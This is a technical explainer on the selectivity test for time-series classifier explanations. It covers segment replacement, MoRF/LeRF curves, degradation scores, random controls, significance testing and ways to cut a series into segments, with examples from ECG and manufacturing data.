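# The selectivity test: checking a time-series classifier's explanations by replacing segments of its input

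## What the test asks of an explanation, and where it came from

A time series is a run of measurements in order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the force inside a press. A time-series classifier is a program that assigns a whole series to a class, such as a normal or abnormal heartbeat, or a sound or faulty part. The most accurate classifiers, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, learn from labelled examples, and nobody can directly read what they have learned. Researchers therefore attach an explanation to a prediction, often by colouring the stretches of the curve that influenced it most. The selectivity test checks such an explanation by replacing the marked stretches with something else, giving the altered series to a model, and measuring how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls.

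In a cable factory, for example, a crimping press squeezes a metal terminal around the bared end of a wire while a sensor records the force throughout the stroke. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting curve into four phases: the terminal settles into the tool, its flanks roll inwards, the tool compresses them around the strands, and the joint springs back. Each phase can serve as a segment, meaning a run of consecutive time points that the tester treats as one unit. A wire that has lost a few strands resists less, so the force during compression is lower. A classifier that rejects such a joint may be responding to that lower force, or it may be responding to an unintended difference in how the engineers prepared their faulty samples. An operator who sees the compression phase shaded red in an explanation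 would want to know which of these caused the rejection.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The shading comes from an attribution, an explanation that gives each time point or segment a score for its influence on a prediction. There are several ways to compute one. Occlusion hides one piece of the input at a time and records the change in the output. Gradient methods use calculus to work out how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) comes from game theory. It treats segments as players in a team and estimates each one's Shapley value, the average amount the player contributes over all the orders in which the team could assemble. The results can conflict: Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, lay five attributions over the same series and box the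 stretches in dispute. (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence.)

Asking an expert which picture looks right does not settle such disputes, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Human approval measures only plausibility. People who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

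An explanation of a heartbeat classifier can be plausible but wrong. *TimeSAE* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series models, takes the QRS interval as the correct explanation for a set of arrhythmia recordings. This interval is the most visible part of a heartbeat trace, the sharp spike as the heart's main chambers contract, and a cardiologist would probably agree with the choice. But if most of the abnormal recordings came from one noisy machine, a classifier could do well by detecting the noise, and an explanation that highlighted the spike would misidentify what the classifier had used.

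Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe two image classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. One used the outline of the horse, while the other relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. An explanation that marks the tag as important looks absurd, but it is faithful to how the second classifier works. They note that removing the tag from the test images would sharply lower the second classifier's accuracy and leave the first one's predictions unchanged, which is a simple version of the selectivity test. An explanation can therefore score well on the test even when the reason it correctly identifies is a bad one.

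### The argument and its premises

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers fall back on indirect measures, and these, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions from one task or model to the next. For the selectivity test the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a segment drives the model's decision, destroying the information in it should hurt the model's performance.
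2. Destroying the segments that the attribution ranks highest does hurt, and hurts more than the same amount of damage at randomly chosen places.
3. So those segments drove the decision, and the attribution was right to rank them highest.

Schlegel and colleagues describe the first step for time series in almost the same way, saying that changing the relevant time points should greatly reduce an accurate model's performance. The second step compares this with a random control, because a steep fall in performance alone might show only that the classifier is fragile. Performance should be best on the original data, worse on the randomly damaged data, and worst on the data with the important parts damaged.

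The argument is logically invalid. "If A then B" and "B" do not together imply "A", because something else may have caused B. The conclusion is only as strong as the case against other causes of the fall, which rests on three further premises.

The first is that the replacement is neutral, removing information without adding any. Zero, a popular replacement value, is far from neutral in a force curve. A stretch of zeros in the compression phase would mean the press met no resistance, which is itself a fault. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that a zero can indicate an anomaly.

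Then there is the premise that segments act separately. Jacovi and Goldberg call it the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. They list it as something that researchers rely on, and decline to endorse it. Its appeal is easy to see in the simplest case. Let a model's score for a class be

*f* = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ,

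where *b* is a constant and *c*ᵢ is the contribution of segment *i*. If replacing a segment sets its contribution to zero, the score falls by exactly *c*ᵢ, whatever has happened to the other segments. Replacing segments in falling order of *c*ᵢ then gives the steepest possible curve, and no other ranking can beat the true one. Now take a classifier that calls a recording abnormal if it finds at least one irregular beat, and a recording with two. Replacing either beat alone changes nothing. An attribution that gives the first beat a high score looks mistaken at the first step of the test, although that beat would have been enough to settle the verdict.

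The last premise is that the model behaves normally on altered input. If a classifier was trained only on complete curves, a curve with a missing segment is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change sharply for that reason alone. Even a replacement that gives no evidence for any class can have this effect. Montavon and colleagues therefore advise keeping the altered input as close as possible to real data, so that the network keeps working reliably throughout the procedure.

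Using the selectivity test to evaluate occlusion is also partly circular, because both perform the same operation. If they use the same segments, replacement value and measure of output, the segment that occlusion ranks first is by construction the one whose replacement causes the largest single drop. This gives occlusion an advantage at the start of the test, but it is only weak evidence that the drop was meaningful.

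### From flipped pixels to force curves

The test began with handwritten digits, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). The paper introduced a method that passes a network's output score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. To check whether the shares reflected how much each pixel mattered to the network, the researchers flipped pixels between white, coded as −1, and black, coded as 1, by multiplying them by −1. Across 1,011 threes and 983 fours, the network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest shares first, but only slowly when they started with the pixels whose shares were closest to zero.

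They also flipped high-scoring pixels that lay outside the digit, on the blank background, and the threes turned into eights. The gap on the left of a three is part of what makes it a three, and the network had learned this. They therefore chose not to grade attributions by how well they covered the inked strokes, because that would have penalised a correct one. They acknowledged that they had picked an easy case. Nearly every pixel in these images is black or white and so has an obvious opposite. They already saw that a neutral replacement is harder to find in photographs, where a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

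Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the experiment into a general procedure for photographs. They replaced nine-by-nine-pixel patches with random values, starting with the most relevant patch, and compared each attribution method with a random ordering. They ran this on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They needed no correct labels because they tracked the score of whichever class the network had predicted. On one collection the gradient-based attributions did worse than the random ordering, which is a good argument for including that control. Samek and colleagues explained that those images differed from the ones the classifier had trained on.

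The name came two years later, when Montavon and colleagues proposed continuity and selectivity as two properties of a good explanation. Continuity requires nearly identical inputs to receive nearly identical explanations. Selectivity requires the explanation to assign its scores to the variables with the strongest effect on the output. They measured selectivity by pixel-flipping and mentioned that others had already applied the procedure to text by setting the numerical codes of the chosen words to zero.

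Schlegel and colleagues applied the test to time series in 2019, using nine public datasets and a tenth dataset of heartbeats. They objected that earlier versions treated input features as independent or as linked only over short distances, whereas the meaning of a point in a time series depends on its neighbours. They therefore altered whole stretches as well as single points, either by reversing the order of the values in a stretch or by replacing each value with the stretch's mean.

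*On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) brought the test to industry and adapted it to regression. Its network predicts how long an aircraft engine will last before it fails, from 20 sensor and flight readings over 160 time steps. The output is a number, so the test can't measure a drop in the model's confidence in a class. Solís-Martín and colleagues credit the idea to Bach and Samek, but they measure how the prediction error grows as they set the top-ranked inputs to zero, ten at a time to save computation. Hofmann and colleagues then brought selectivity back to classification in their crimping study. They attribute the measure to Solís-Martín and colleagues, and they train a new model on each altered version of the data.

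### Three measures under one name

The word "selectivity" therefore now refers to three different quantities. The first two use the original classifier or predictor without further training, and the third uses retrained models.

| Source | Model | What the number records | Sign of a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon and colleagues | Frozen | Area under the falling output curve | Low area |
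| Solís-Martín and colleagues | Frozen | Area under the rising error curve | High area |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Retrained for each altered dataset | Test accuracy without the chosen segments | Low accuracy where the attribution is high |

Some invented figures show why the direction flips between the first two. Suppose a classifier's confidence starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as the tester replaces three segments in order of rank. The average height of that curve, a simple stand-in for its area, is 0.4. A poorer ranking of the same segments might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with an average of 0.575. Both curves end at the same point because all three segments have been replaced by then, but the better ranking lowers confidence sooner. With prediction errors, the better ranking has the higher average. A good ranking might produce errors of 5, 15, 20 and 22 (average 15.5), where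 a poor one produces 5, 7, 14 and 22 (average 12). Readers therefore can't tell whether a selectivity of 0.8 is good unless they know which curve it came from.

Hofmann and colleagues' version departs further. It yields one accuracy for each set of missing segments and no overall score for the attribution, so the reader has to compare the pattern of accuracies with the pattern of attribution scores. It also retrains the model, so its accuracies depend on what a new model can learn from the remaining data, whereas a frozen model's losses come from the model whose decision needs explaining. If missing strands leave a trace in two phases of the force curve, a new model can learn from whichever phase remains, even if the original model used only one.

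Recent papers use close relatives of all three, mostly under other names and with the same inconsistency about whether a higher or lower score is better. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) sets the top 15% of inputs to zero and counts a larger loss of performance as greater faithfulness. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) reports the area under a frozen classifier's accuracy curve, where lower is better, while *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports the area above the curve, where higher is better. *AnchorMoE* (2026) retrains an evaluating model on only the top 20% of time steps, and higher accuracy is better because the important parts are kept.

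Quantus, a Python library of measures for grading explanations, has a function called Selectivity that follows Montavon and colleagues. It blackens patches of an image, eight pixels wide by default, and treats lower scores as better. According to the documentation, the function is only for images, and other kinds of data may require changes to the code. This restriction is easy to miss because the library as a whole does handle time series, according to its *Tutorial SFB Spring School 2023* (2023). Anyone who wants to use this measure on a heartbeat or a force curve has to decide what will replace the square patch and the colour black.

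## How the test is run and scored

In its basic form the test uses a frozen model and feeds it altered copies of series that it did not train on. The tester also needs an attribution method, a way of cutting each series into segments, and a replacement value. A run then goes as follows:

1. Give the classifier an unaltered series. Record the class it predicts and the probability it gives that class.
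2. Compute the attribution for this prediction. If it scores single time points, average the scores within each segment.
3. Rank the segments from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Put the replacement value in place of the top-ranked segment.
5. Run the classifier on the altered series and record the probability of the class from step 1.
6. Replace the next segment in the ranking as well, and predict again. Go on until no original segment remains, or until a limit set in advance.
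7. Plot the recorded probabilities against the share of the series replaced, and take the average height of the curve or the area under it.
8. Do the same for every series in the test set and average the results.

The tester computes the attribution once and keeps its ranking, because the test checks whether that attribution correctly explains the original prediction. Ten segments need only ten extra predictions, which take little computation, but attributions can take far more. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, tested twelve attribution methods on networks that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They computed more than 1.5 million attributions and kept their test set small to make that feasible.

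In step 3, the tester has to decide how to rank segments with negative scores. A negative score marks a segment as evidence against the predicted class, so replacing that segment should raise the class's probability. Ranking by signed score puts these segments last. Ranking by absolute size, as Arends and colleagues did, can put a strongly negative segment near the top, and the rise in probability from replacing it will then offset part of the fall from replacing its neighbours in the ranking.

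### One threshold or a whole curve

The cheapest version of the test stops after a single replacement. In their 2019 experiments Schlegel and colleagues changed every time point whose attribution exceeded the 90th percentile for that series, roughly the top tenth, and measured accuracy once. A year later Schlegel, Keim and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, published a plan for a larger study with three ways of choosing the points:

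- the top 5%;
- every point above a threshold that depends on the attribution's own maximum and mean, namely max − 0.1 × (max − mean);
- every point above a fixed score such as 0.8.

Only the top 5% rule fixes how much of the series changes. If an attribution has a maximum of 1 and a mean of 0.2, the second rule sets the threshold at 0.92. A smooth attribution might have forty points above that threshold and a spiky one only a single point, so the smooth one would look more faithful just because more points were replaced. To account for this, the plan was to match the random control to the number of points chosen and to add two further controls with 10% more and 10% fewer points.

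A single measurement also doesn't show how accuracy changed along the way. Two attributions may both bring accuracy down to 0.5 by the time a tenth of the series has been replaced, though one does so within the first 1% and the other only at the end. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, add that a curve can show the output falling, recovering and falling again, which can signal an unsuitable replacement value or a poor ranking. They also describe an intermediate version from a later study by Schlegel's group, which starts with a threshold at the 90th percentile, lowers it in steps, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. This reflects how quickly the class changes but not how far the confidence fell, and it doesn't test the segments at the bottom of the ranking.

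Researchers reduce a full curve to a single number in many ways. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the average change, the area over the curve, the area under it and the area between two curves, among others. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, plot the loss of accuracy and scale both axes from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is then the average loss, so it is easier to interpret than most of these measures.

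### Accuracy or probability

Many studies record accuracy in step 5 instead of probability. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a crimp a probability of 0.99 of being faulty, and replacing one segment lowers this to 0.55. The classifier still predicts a fault, so accuracy does not change. A second replacement that lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the prediction, although its effect is much smaller. These jumps average out over thousands of series, but may not over a hundred. Probability gives more information about each series and does not require correct labels. However, many networks give probabilities very close to 1, which may hardly change until much of the evidence has been removed.

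Accuracy can rise during the test. If one misleading segment caused the classifier to misclassify a series, a faithful attribution ranks that segment first, and replacing it may correct the mistake. Tracking the probability of the originally predicted class avoids this problem, because that probability should fall whether or not the prediction was right.

Accuracy is also a poor guide when one class is rare. If 4% of parts are faulty, a classifier that labels every part fault-free is 96% accurate. Some testers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier finds. Arends and colleagues use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen recording with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

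### Deletion, insertion and the degradation score

The procedure above is a deletion test. An insertion test instead starts from a series made entirely of replacement values and restores the original segments, highest-ranked first. A good attribution raises the probability quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, ran both tests on a network that recognises 15 kinds of disturbance in mains voltage. They compared plain occlusion with three other methods. One averages the occlusion results from 100 slightly varied copies of the network. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs. KernelSHAP had the worst deletion score, 0.338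 against 0.294 for plain occlusion. Chen and colleagues write that it trailed on every criterion, but its insertion score was better than plain occlusion's, 0.457 against 0.450.

The two tests can disagree because they examine opposite ends of the ranking. With ten segments, restoring the top three to an empty series gives the same input as deleting the bottom seven from the full one. So the insertion curve is a deletion curve for the reverse ranking, read from right to left, as long as the replacement values are the same each time. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues make this point about their own plots in *Time to Focus* (2022).

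This leads to the standard pair of curves. The most-relevant-first curve (MoRF) records the model's output as the tester replaces segments in falling order of attribution. The least-relevant-first curve (LeRF) records it as the tester replaces them in rising order. A faithful attribution should give a MoRF curve that falls early and a LeRF curve that stays high for a long time. The degradation score is the average gap between them over *m* steps:

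DS = (1/*m*) × Σ (LeRF*ᵢ* − MoRF*ᵢ*), with *i* running from 1 to *m*.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions* (2025) credits the score to Schulz and colleagues, and its first use on time series to Šimić and colleagues. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that replacing the high-ranked segments did more harm than replacing the low-ranked ones. The score for a whole test set is usually the mean over all series, according to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025).

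Here is an invented example, for a series that the classifier originally assigned to its class with a probability of 0.95:

| Segments replaced | LeRF | MoRF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The gaps add up to 1.19, and dividing by three gives a degradation score of 0.397. Replacing the top-ranked segment alone lowered the probability by 0.35, whereas replacing the bottom-ranked one lowered it by 0.01.

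The score depends on how many segments the tester replaces. If this series has four segments, both orders produce the same fully replaced series after the fourth replacement. The last gap is then zero, and the score drops to 1.19 / 4 = 0.298 even though the attribution and the model are unchanged. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs that replace the same share of the series in steps of the same size.

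The scores also depend on how far the probability can fall. Suppose the classifier still gives the class a probability of 0.30 when every segment has been replaced. No ranking could then produce a gap much wider than 0.65. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) corrects for this by rescaling the output so that the original series scores one and the fully replaced series zero. In the example, this divides every gap by 0.65 and raises the three-step score from 0.397 to 0.61. The correction makes different series easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the original and fully replaced series have similar probabilities, because dividing by a very small number can make a trivial gap large.

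Chen and colleagues do not report a degradation score, but subtracting their deletion area from their insertion area approximates it well. The result is 0.198 for the averaged occlusion, 0.158 for LIME, 0.156 for plain occlusion and 0.119 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP scores lowest because its respectable insertion score does not make up for its poor deletion score.

### Why compare both orders

Simic, Sabol and Veas argued in *Perturbation Effect* (2022) that the MoRF curve alone can mislead, and their 2025 paper explains why in detail. The most serious reason involves the replacement value. In one of their illustrations, the probability falls from 1 to 0 after a single replacement when the most relevant segments are replaced first, and almost as quickly when the least relevant are. The replacement had pushed the series out of distribution, so it hardly mattered which segments were replaced.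 The MoRF curve alone would make the attribution look excellent, but the gap between the two curves is close to zero.

A useless attribution can also produce a plausible MoRF curve. When Šimić and colleagues assigned relevance scores at random, the MoRF curve declined gently and would have looked like the result of a mediocre explanation. The LeRF curve declined in much the same way, which revealed that the ranking was uninformative. Other attributions rank the segments backwards. On the MoRF curve alone, these look worse than random, and a tester would probably discard them. Their degradation score is clearly negative, however, so a tester who checks it can reverse the ranking and use it.

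The plain degradation score gives gaps at every step equal weight. Šimić and colleagues think early gaps are better evidence, since they come from the segments the attribution ranked highest and lowest. Their Decaying Degradation Score multiplies the gap at point *i* of *n* by ((*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*)³ and divides the total by the largest possible total. The untouched series counts as the first point, where the gap is always zero. In the example above, the three gaps receive 75%, 22% and 3% of the weight, and the score is 0.376.

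The weighting matters more when the gaps are uneven. Gaps of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.19 have the same plain score as those gaps in reverse order, because both sets add up to 1.19, but the weighted score is 0.54 for the first order and 0.25 for the second. With forty steps the weighting is less drastic, though the first ten steps still get about two thirds of the total weight. An operator who will look only at the two or three darkest patches of a force curve has good reason to prefer the weighted score. But that score depends heavily on a few early measurements, and if the evidence is spread over many segments, even a perfect ranking will score low.

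An average can also hide that an attribution works for some series and fails for others. Šimić and colleagues therefore use the Perturbation Effect Size, their name for the share of series with a positive weighted score minus the share with a negative one. If 80 series out of 100 score above zero, 15 below and 5 exactly zero, the result is 0.65. This measures consistency regardless of the size of the scores, so a method that scores barely above zero on every series gets a perfect 1.

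The Consistency-Magnitude Index, introduced in 2025, is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of the weighted score and the effect size, so it is low whenever either of them is low. For example, a weighted score of 0.05 and an effect size of 0.9 give an index of only 0.09. If the two have opposite signs, the index is zero. Because the index uses absolute values, an attribution that consistently ranks segments backwards scores as high as one that ranks them correctly, so readers also have to check the signs.

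### Random controls

A random ranking has an expected degradation score of zero, because its reverse is also random and the two curves coincide on average. Šimić and colleagues conclude that their score needs no bad attribution for comparison. A score from a single order or a single threshold has no such reference point, and the early results on time series show how badly it needs one.

Besides LIME and SHAP, Schlegel and colleagues' 2019 experiments covered saliency maps, which are plain gradients, the layer-wise method of Bach and colleagues (LRP), and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. These are the average changes in accuracy over their ten datasets, normalised by the original accuracy, for a small convolutional network (CNN), a type that slides short filters along the series:

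| Points chosen by | Set to zero | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Saliency maps | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Random control | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Replacing DeepLIFT's points with zeros lowers the network's performance by 0.48, compared with 0.17 for random points, a difference of 0.31 in DeepLIFT's favour. Inversion replaces each value with the series' maximum minus that value. Here DeepLIFT's points and random points both lower performance by 0.45, and those chosen by LRP and LIME lower it by less. Inversion therefore could not distinguish DeepLIFT from chance, probably because it changes many values so much that the network fails whichever points are chosen. DeepLIFT's results are similar in both versions of the test, so this problem shows up only in the comparison with random points.

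The control also exposes failures. On a recurrent network, which reads the series one step at a time, changing DeepLIFT's points did not change accuracy under any of the four kinds of replacement, while changing random points lowered accuracy by between 0.03 and 0.23. DeepLIFT may have ranked the points backwards, or the software may not have worked with that network. The experiment did not include a LeRF curve, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The results also have no error bars, so the gap of 0.01 between LIME and random in the column for zeros is not evidence of a difference.

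Replacing randomly chosen segments can be too weak a control. Many recordings contain long flat stretches, or zeros added to make all series the same length. Any ranking that puts those stretches last will do better than the random control and get a positive degradation score, even if it orders everything else by chance. Drawing the random segments only from the active part of the series makes the comparison stricter.

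### How recent studies run the test

*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) includes the random control in the score. The method replaces segments in order of attribution, tracks the F1 score, and subtracts the area under that curve from the area under the curve for randomly chosen segments. A score of zero means the explanation did no better than random, and higher scores are better. The best scores were 0.21 on heartbeat data and 0.25 on current and voltage recordings from arc welding.

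On a third dataset, vibrations from computer-controlled milling machines, most of the scores were within a few hundredths of zero. For one transformer network all five attribution methods scored 0.00, but this doesn't show that all five were wrong. In this dataset 96% of the recordings belong to one class, and a classifier that always names that class has an F1 score of 0.49 when averaged over the two classes. The transformer's average under random replacement was also 0.49, so it probably gave the same answer to every altered series. If so, no ranking could have made a difference. Schlegel and colleagues anticipated such a case in their 2020 plan and treated it as the sign of a flawed model. Hahn and colleagues report the random control's own score next to the difference, which lets a reader notice such cases.

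Chen and colleagues deleted one 64-sample window at a time for every method, which gave ten steps for a 640-sample waveform. Occlusion had scored windows of this size, equal to one full cycle of the mains voltage, while LIME and KernelSHAP had scored blocks of 16 samples. Deleting in blocks of 16 would have favored LIME and KernelSHAP. Chen and colleagues also replaced each window on its own and checked whether windows with higher scores caused larger drops. The rank correlation was 0.05 for LIME and 0.03 for KernelSHAP. It was also weak for occlusion, at 0.22, even though tests of this kind inherently favor that method.

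Arends and colleagues replaced the top-ranked points 1% at a time, up to 30%, and ran the network again after each step. The networks began with AUROCs above 0.95. By the end, the AUROC had fallen to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, to 0.65 for three other methods, and to 0.75 for most of the rest. It fell only to 0.92 for GradCAM, which relies on the activity of a late layer of the network. The researchers don't describe replacing points in random order for comparison, so it is unclear whether GradCAM's choices were slightly better than chance or worse. The ranking of the methods also doesn't establish which ones are faithful. SmoothGrad did best on this test, but its attributions kept some of their original pattern even after the researchers replaced all the network's learned parameters with random values.

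Some studies add segments instead of removing them. Mercier and colleagues started from a series of zeros, restored the most important points first, and measured how many they needed before 90% of the predictions matched the originals. On a heartbeat dataset, they needed 6% of the points with feature ablation, a method related to occlusion, and 32% with saliency maps. On a dataset where a single odd point makes a series anomalous, 1% was enough for all twelve methods. They took this as a sign that very little of the data determines the class. The network may instead have already been classifying almost empty series as normal, which would match most of the original predictions because most of the series were normal.

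*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) also restores the highest-ranked points first, but retrains the model at each stage. It reports the area over the whole range and over the first 20% separately, with a random ranking as the control. On engine recordings, LIME scored higher than the random ranking over the first 20% (10.5 to 8.9) but lower over the whole range (66.9 to 73.9). LIME had apparently found some useful points but ordered the rest badly, and the area over the whole range alone would have hidden its early success.

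### Sampling error and significance

Even a sound test gives noisy results on a small test set. If a classifier's true accuracy after replacement is 0.80, its measured accuracy on 100 series has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so values from 0.72 to 0.88 would not be surprising. Mercier and colleagues used 100 series per dataset to limit computation. On their dataset for detecting faces from brain recordings, the network's F1 score was 0.60 on the full test set and 0.71 on the chosen 100, before any segments were replaced. That difference is as large as many of the differences between attribution methods in this literature.

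Counting recordings can overstate the amount of evidence. Arends and colleagues tested on 1,351 ECGs from only 250 patients, and two recordings of the same heart are likely to be similar. The margin of error around an accuracy of 0.80 would be about 0.02 either way if all the recordings were independent, and about 0.05 if each patient's recordings behaved identically. The true margin lies between these, and an analyst can estimate it by resampling whole patients instead of single recordings. There is even less evidence on rare conditions such as low QRS voltage (an unusually small main spike), which only 37 of the ECGs showed.

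A significance test should compare the attribution with the random control, or two attributions with each other, at the same amount of replacement. Comparing accuracy after replacement with the original accuracy is nearly useless, because almost any damage lowers accuracy, and a tiny *p*-value would confirm only that it did. The test should also be paired, which means computing the difference for each series and then testing whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

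Pairing matters because some series are much easier to disrupt than others, whichever method chooses the segments. Suppose two methods have mean degradation scores of 0.34 and 0.30 on 100 series, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the tester treats them as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.042, so the gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. But if the differences within each series have a standard deviation of only 0.15, the paired standard error is 0.015, and the gap is more than two and a half times the standard error. For a random control, the tester should average several random orderings per series before taking the difference, since a single ordering may score well by chance.

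The points along a curve are not separate observations, because each altered series contains all the earlier replacements. Thirty steps on one recording still count as one recording. Testing many methods also raises the chance of a false positive. If twelve useless methods each face an independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Chen and colleagues use the Holm correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. They apply it to paired differences over five test sets and report confidence intervals for their main comparisons of how well an explanation locates the disturbance. Their deletion and insertion scores come from 300 waveforms in one test set and have no error bars, so it is unclear whether the averaged occlusion's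 lead of 0.03 in deletion would hold in a new sample.

To show that an attribution is faithful to one particular classifier, a tester repeats the test on many series with that classifier. A claim about the attribution method in general also requires repeating it on several trained networks. Hahn and colleagues trained each of their classifiers five times from different random starting points. For a transformer on the heartbeat data, the attribution based on the network's own attention weights averaged 0.00 relative to random, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across the five networks. It was probably better than chance for some of them and worse for others, even though all five had the same design and training data.

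## How the series is cut into segments

A single time point is a poor unit for the selectivity test because its value is usually close to those on either side. An electrocardiograph that takes 500 readings a second, for example, records a value every two milliseconds. Replacing one of these values removes almost no information, so the classifier's output may hardly change even if the point lies in a decisive stretch. The replacement can also add a feature that real recordings rarely contain. A zero in the middle of a high stretch creates a spike one reading wide, which may change the output a lot. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) makes a similar objection to the random noise that standard LIME adds, which breaks the tendency of nearby values to resemble each other.

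Scoring single points also takes much more computation than scoring segments. Exact Shapley values for ten segments need the model's output on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, whereas 150 points would need 2¹⁵⁰. Estimates from a sample of the combinations become noisier as the number of segments or points grows.

Grouping points has drawbacks too. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) point out in *timeXplain* that it assumes temporal coherence, meaning that the points in a segment affect the prediction in similar ways. This is plausible for short segments but less so for long ones. A segment that covers two peaks and the flat stretch between them gets a single score, which doesn't show which part mattered. After preliminary experiments, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues used about one segment for every five points, with a maximum of 30 segments. Solís-Martín and colleagues suspect that large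 groups lower an attribution's selectivity because an important group can contain unimportant points.

### Ways to cut

The simplest method is to cut the series into equal windows, such as ten windows of 15 points for a series of 150. This takes no computation but ignores the shape of the curve. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), who adapted LIME to forecasting models in *TS-MULE*, warn that fixed windows can split an important pattern or be the wrong size for it.

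Another method puts the boundaries where they leave each segment as flat as possible. Solís-Martín and colleagues define the error of a segment that runs from point *i* to point *j* as

ε(*i*, *j*) = Σ (*x*ₖ − *x̄*ᵢⱼ)², with *k* running from *i* to *j*,

where *x̄*ᵢⱼ is the segment's mean. An algorithm then finds the boundaries with the smallest total error. Take the values 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4. Two equal windows have a total error of 10.7, all of it from the first window, while a cut after the second value has an error of zero. The tester has to fix the number of segments or penalise extra ones, because the error is always zero when every point is its own segment. The method suits signals that move in steps. On a steady slope it has no natural place to cut and simply chops the slope into pieces.

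Change-point methods also look for other kinds of change. *LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) finds the closest match for each short window elsewhere in the series and considers a boundary where adjacent windows have different matches. ClaSP trains a small classifier to tell the two sides of a possible split apart and treats easy separation as a sign of a boundary. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) compares the distribution of values on the two sides of a possible split and accepts the split only if the difference is larger than random reshuffling would usually produce.

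Domain experts can also define the segments. Cardiologists already divide a heartbeat into parts such as the QRS complex, and the crimping engineers use four phases of unequal length. An operator can act on "the compression phase" more easily than on "points 61 to 75". However, the classifier could rely on a pattern that crosses these divisions, such as the last few points of one phase and the first few of the next.

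Finally, the model can guide the cuts. Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, start from an attribution for single points, which they describe as "spiky". Their algorithm extends a segment from a high-scoring point, choosing the end that gives the largest sum of absolute scores plus a small bonus for each point included. This produces compact explanations, but if a tester compares attributions that each create their own segments, a difference in the results may come from the cuts and not from the ranking. The tester should fix one set of segments beforehand and use it for every attribution.

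### Do elaborate cuts beat equal windows?

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight segmentation methods in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. The methods were equal windows, ClaSP, the LIMESegment method, and five others that look for boundaries by repeatedly splitting the series, repeatedly merging small pieces, using information gain, fitting bell curves to the segments, or detecting shifts in a transformed version of the series. They computed a SHAP value for every segment and graded the resulting explanations.

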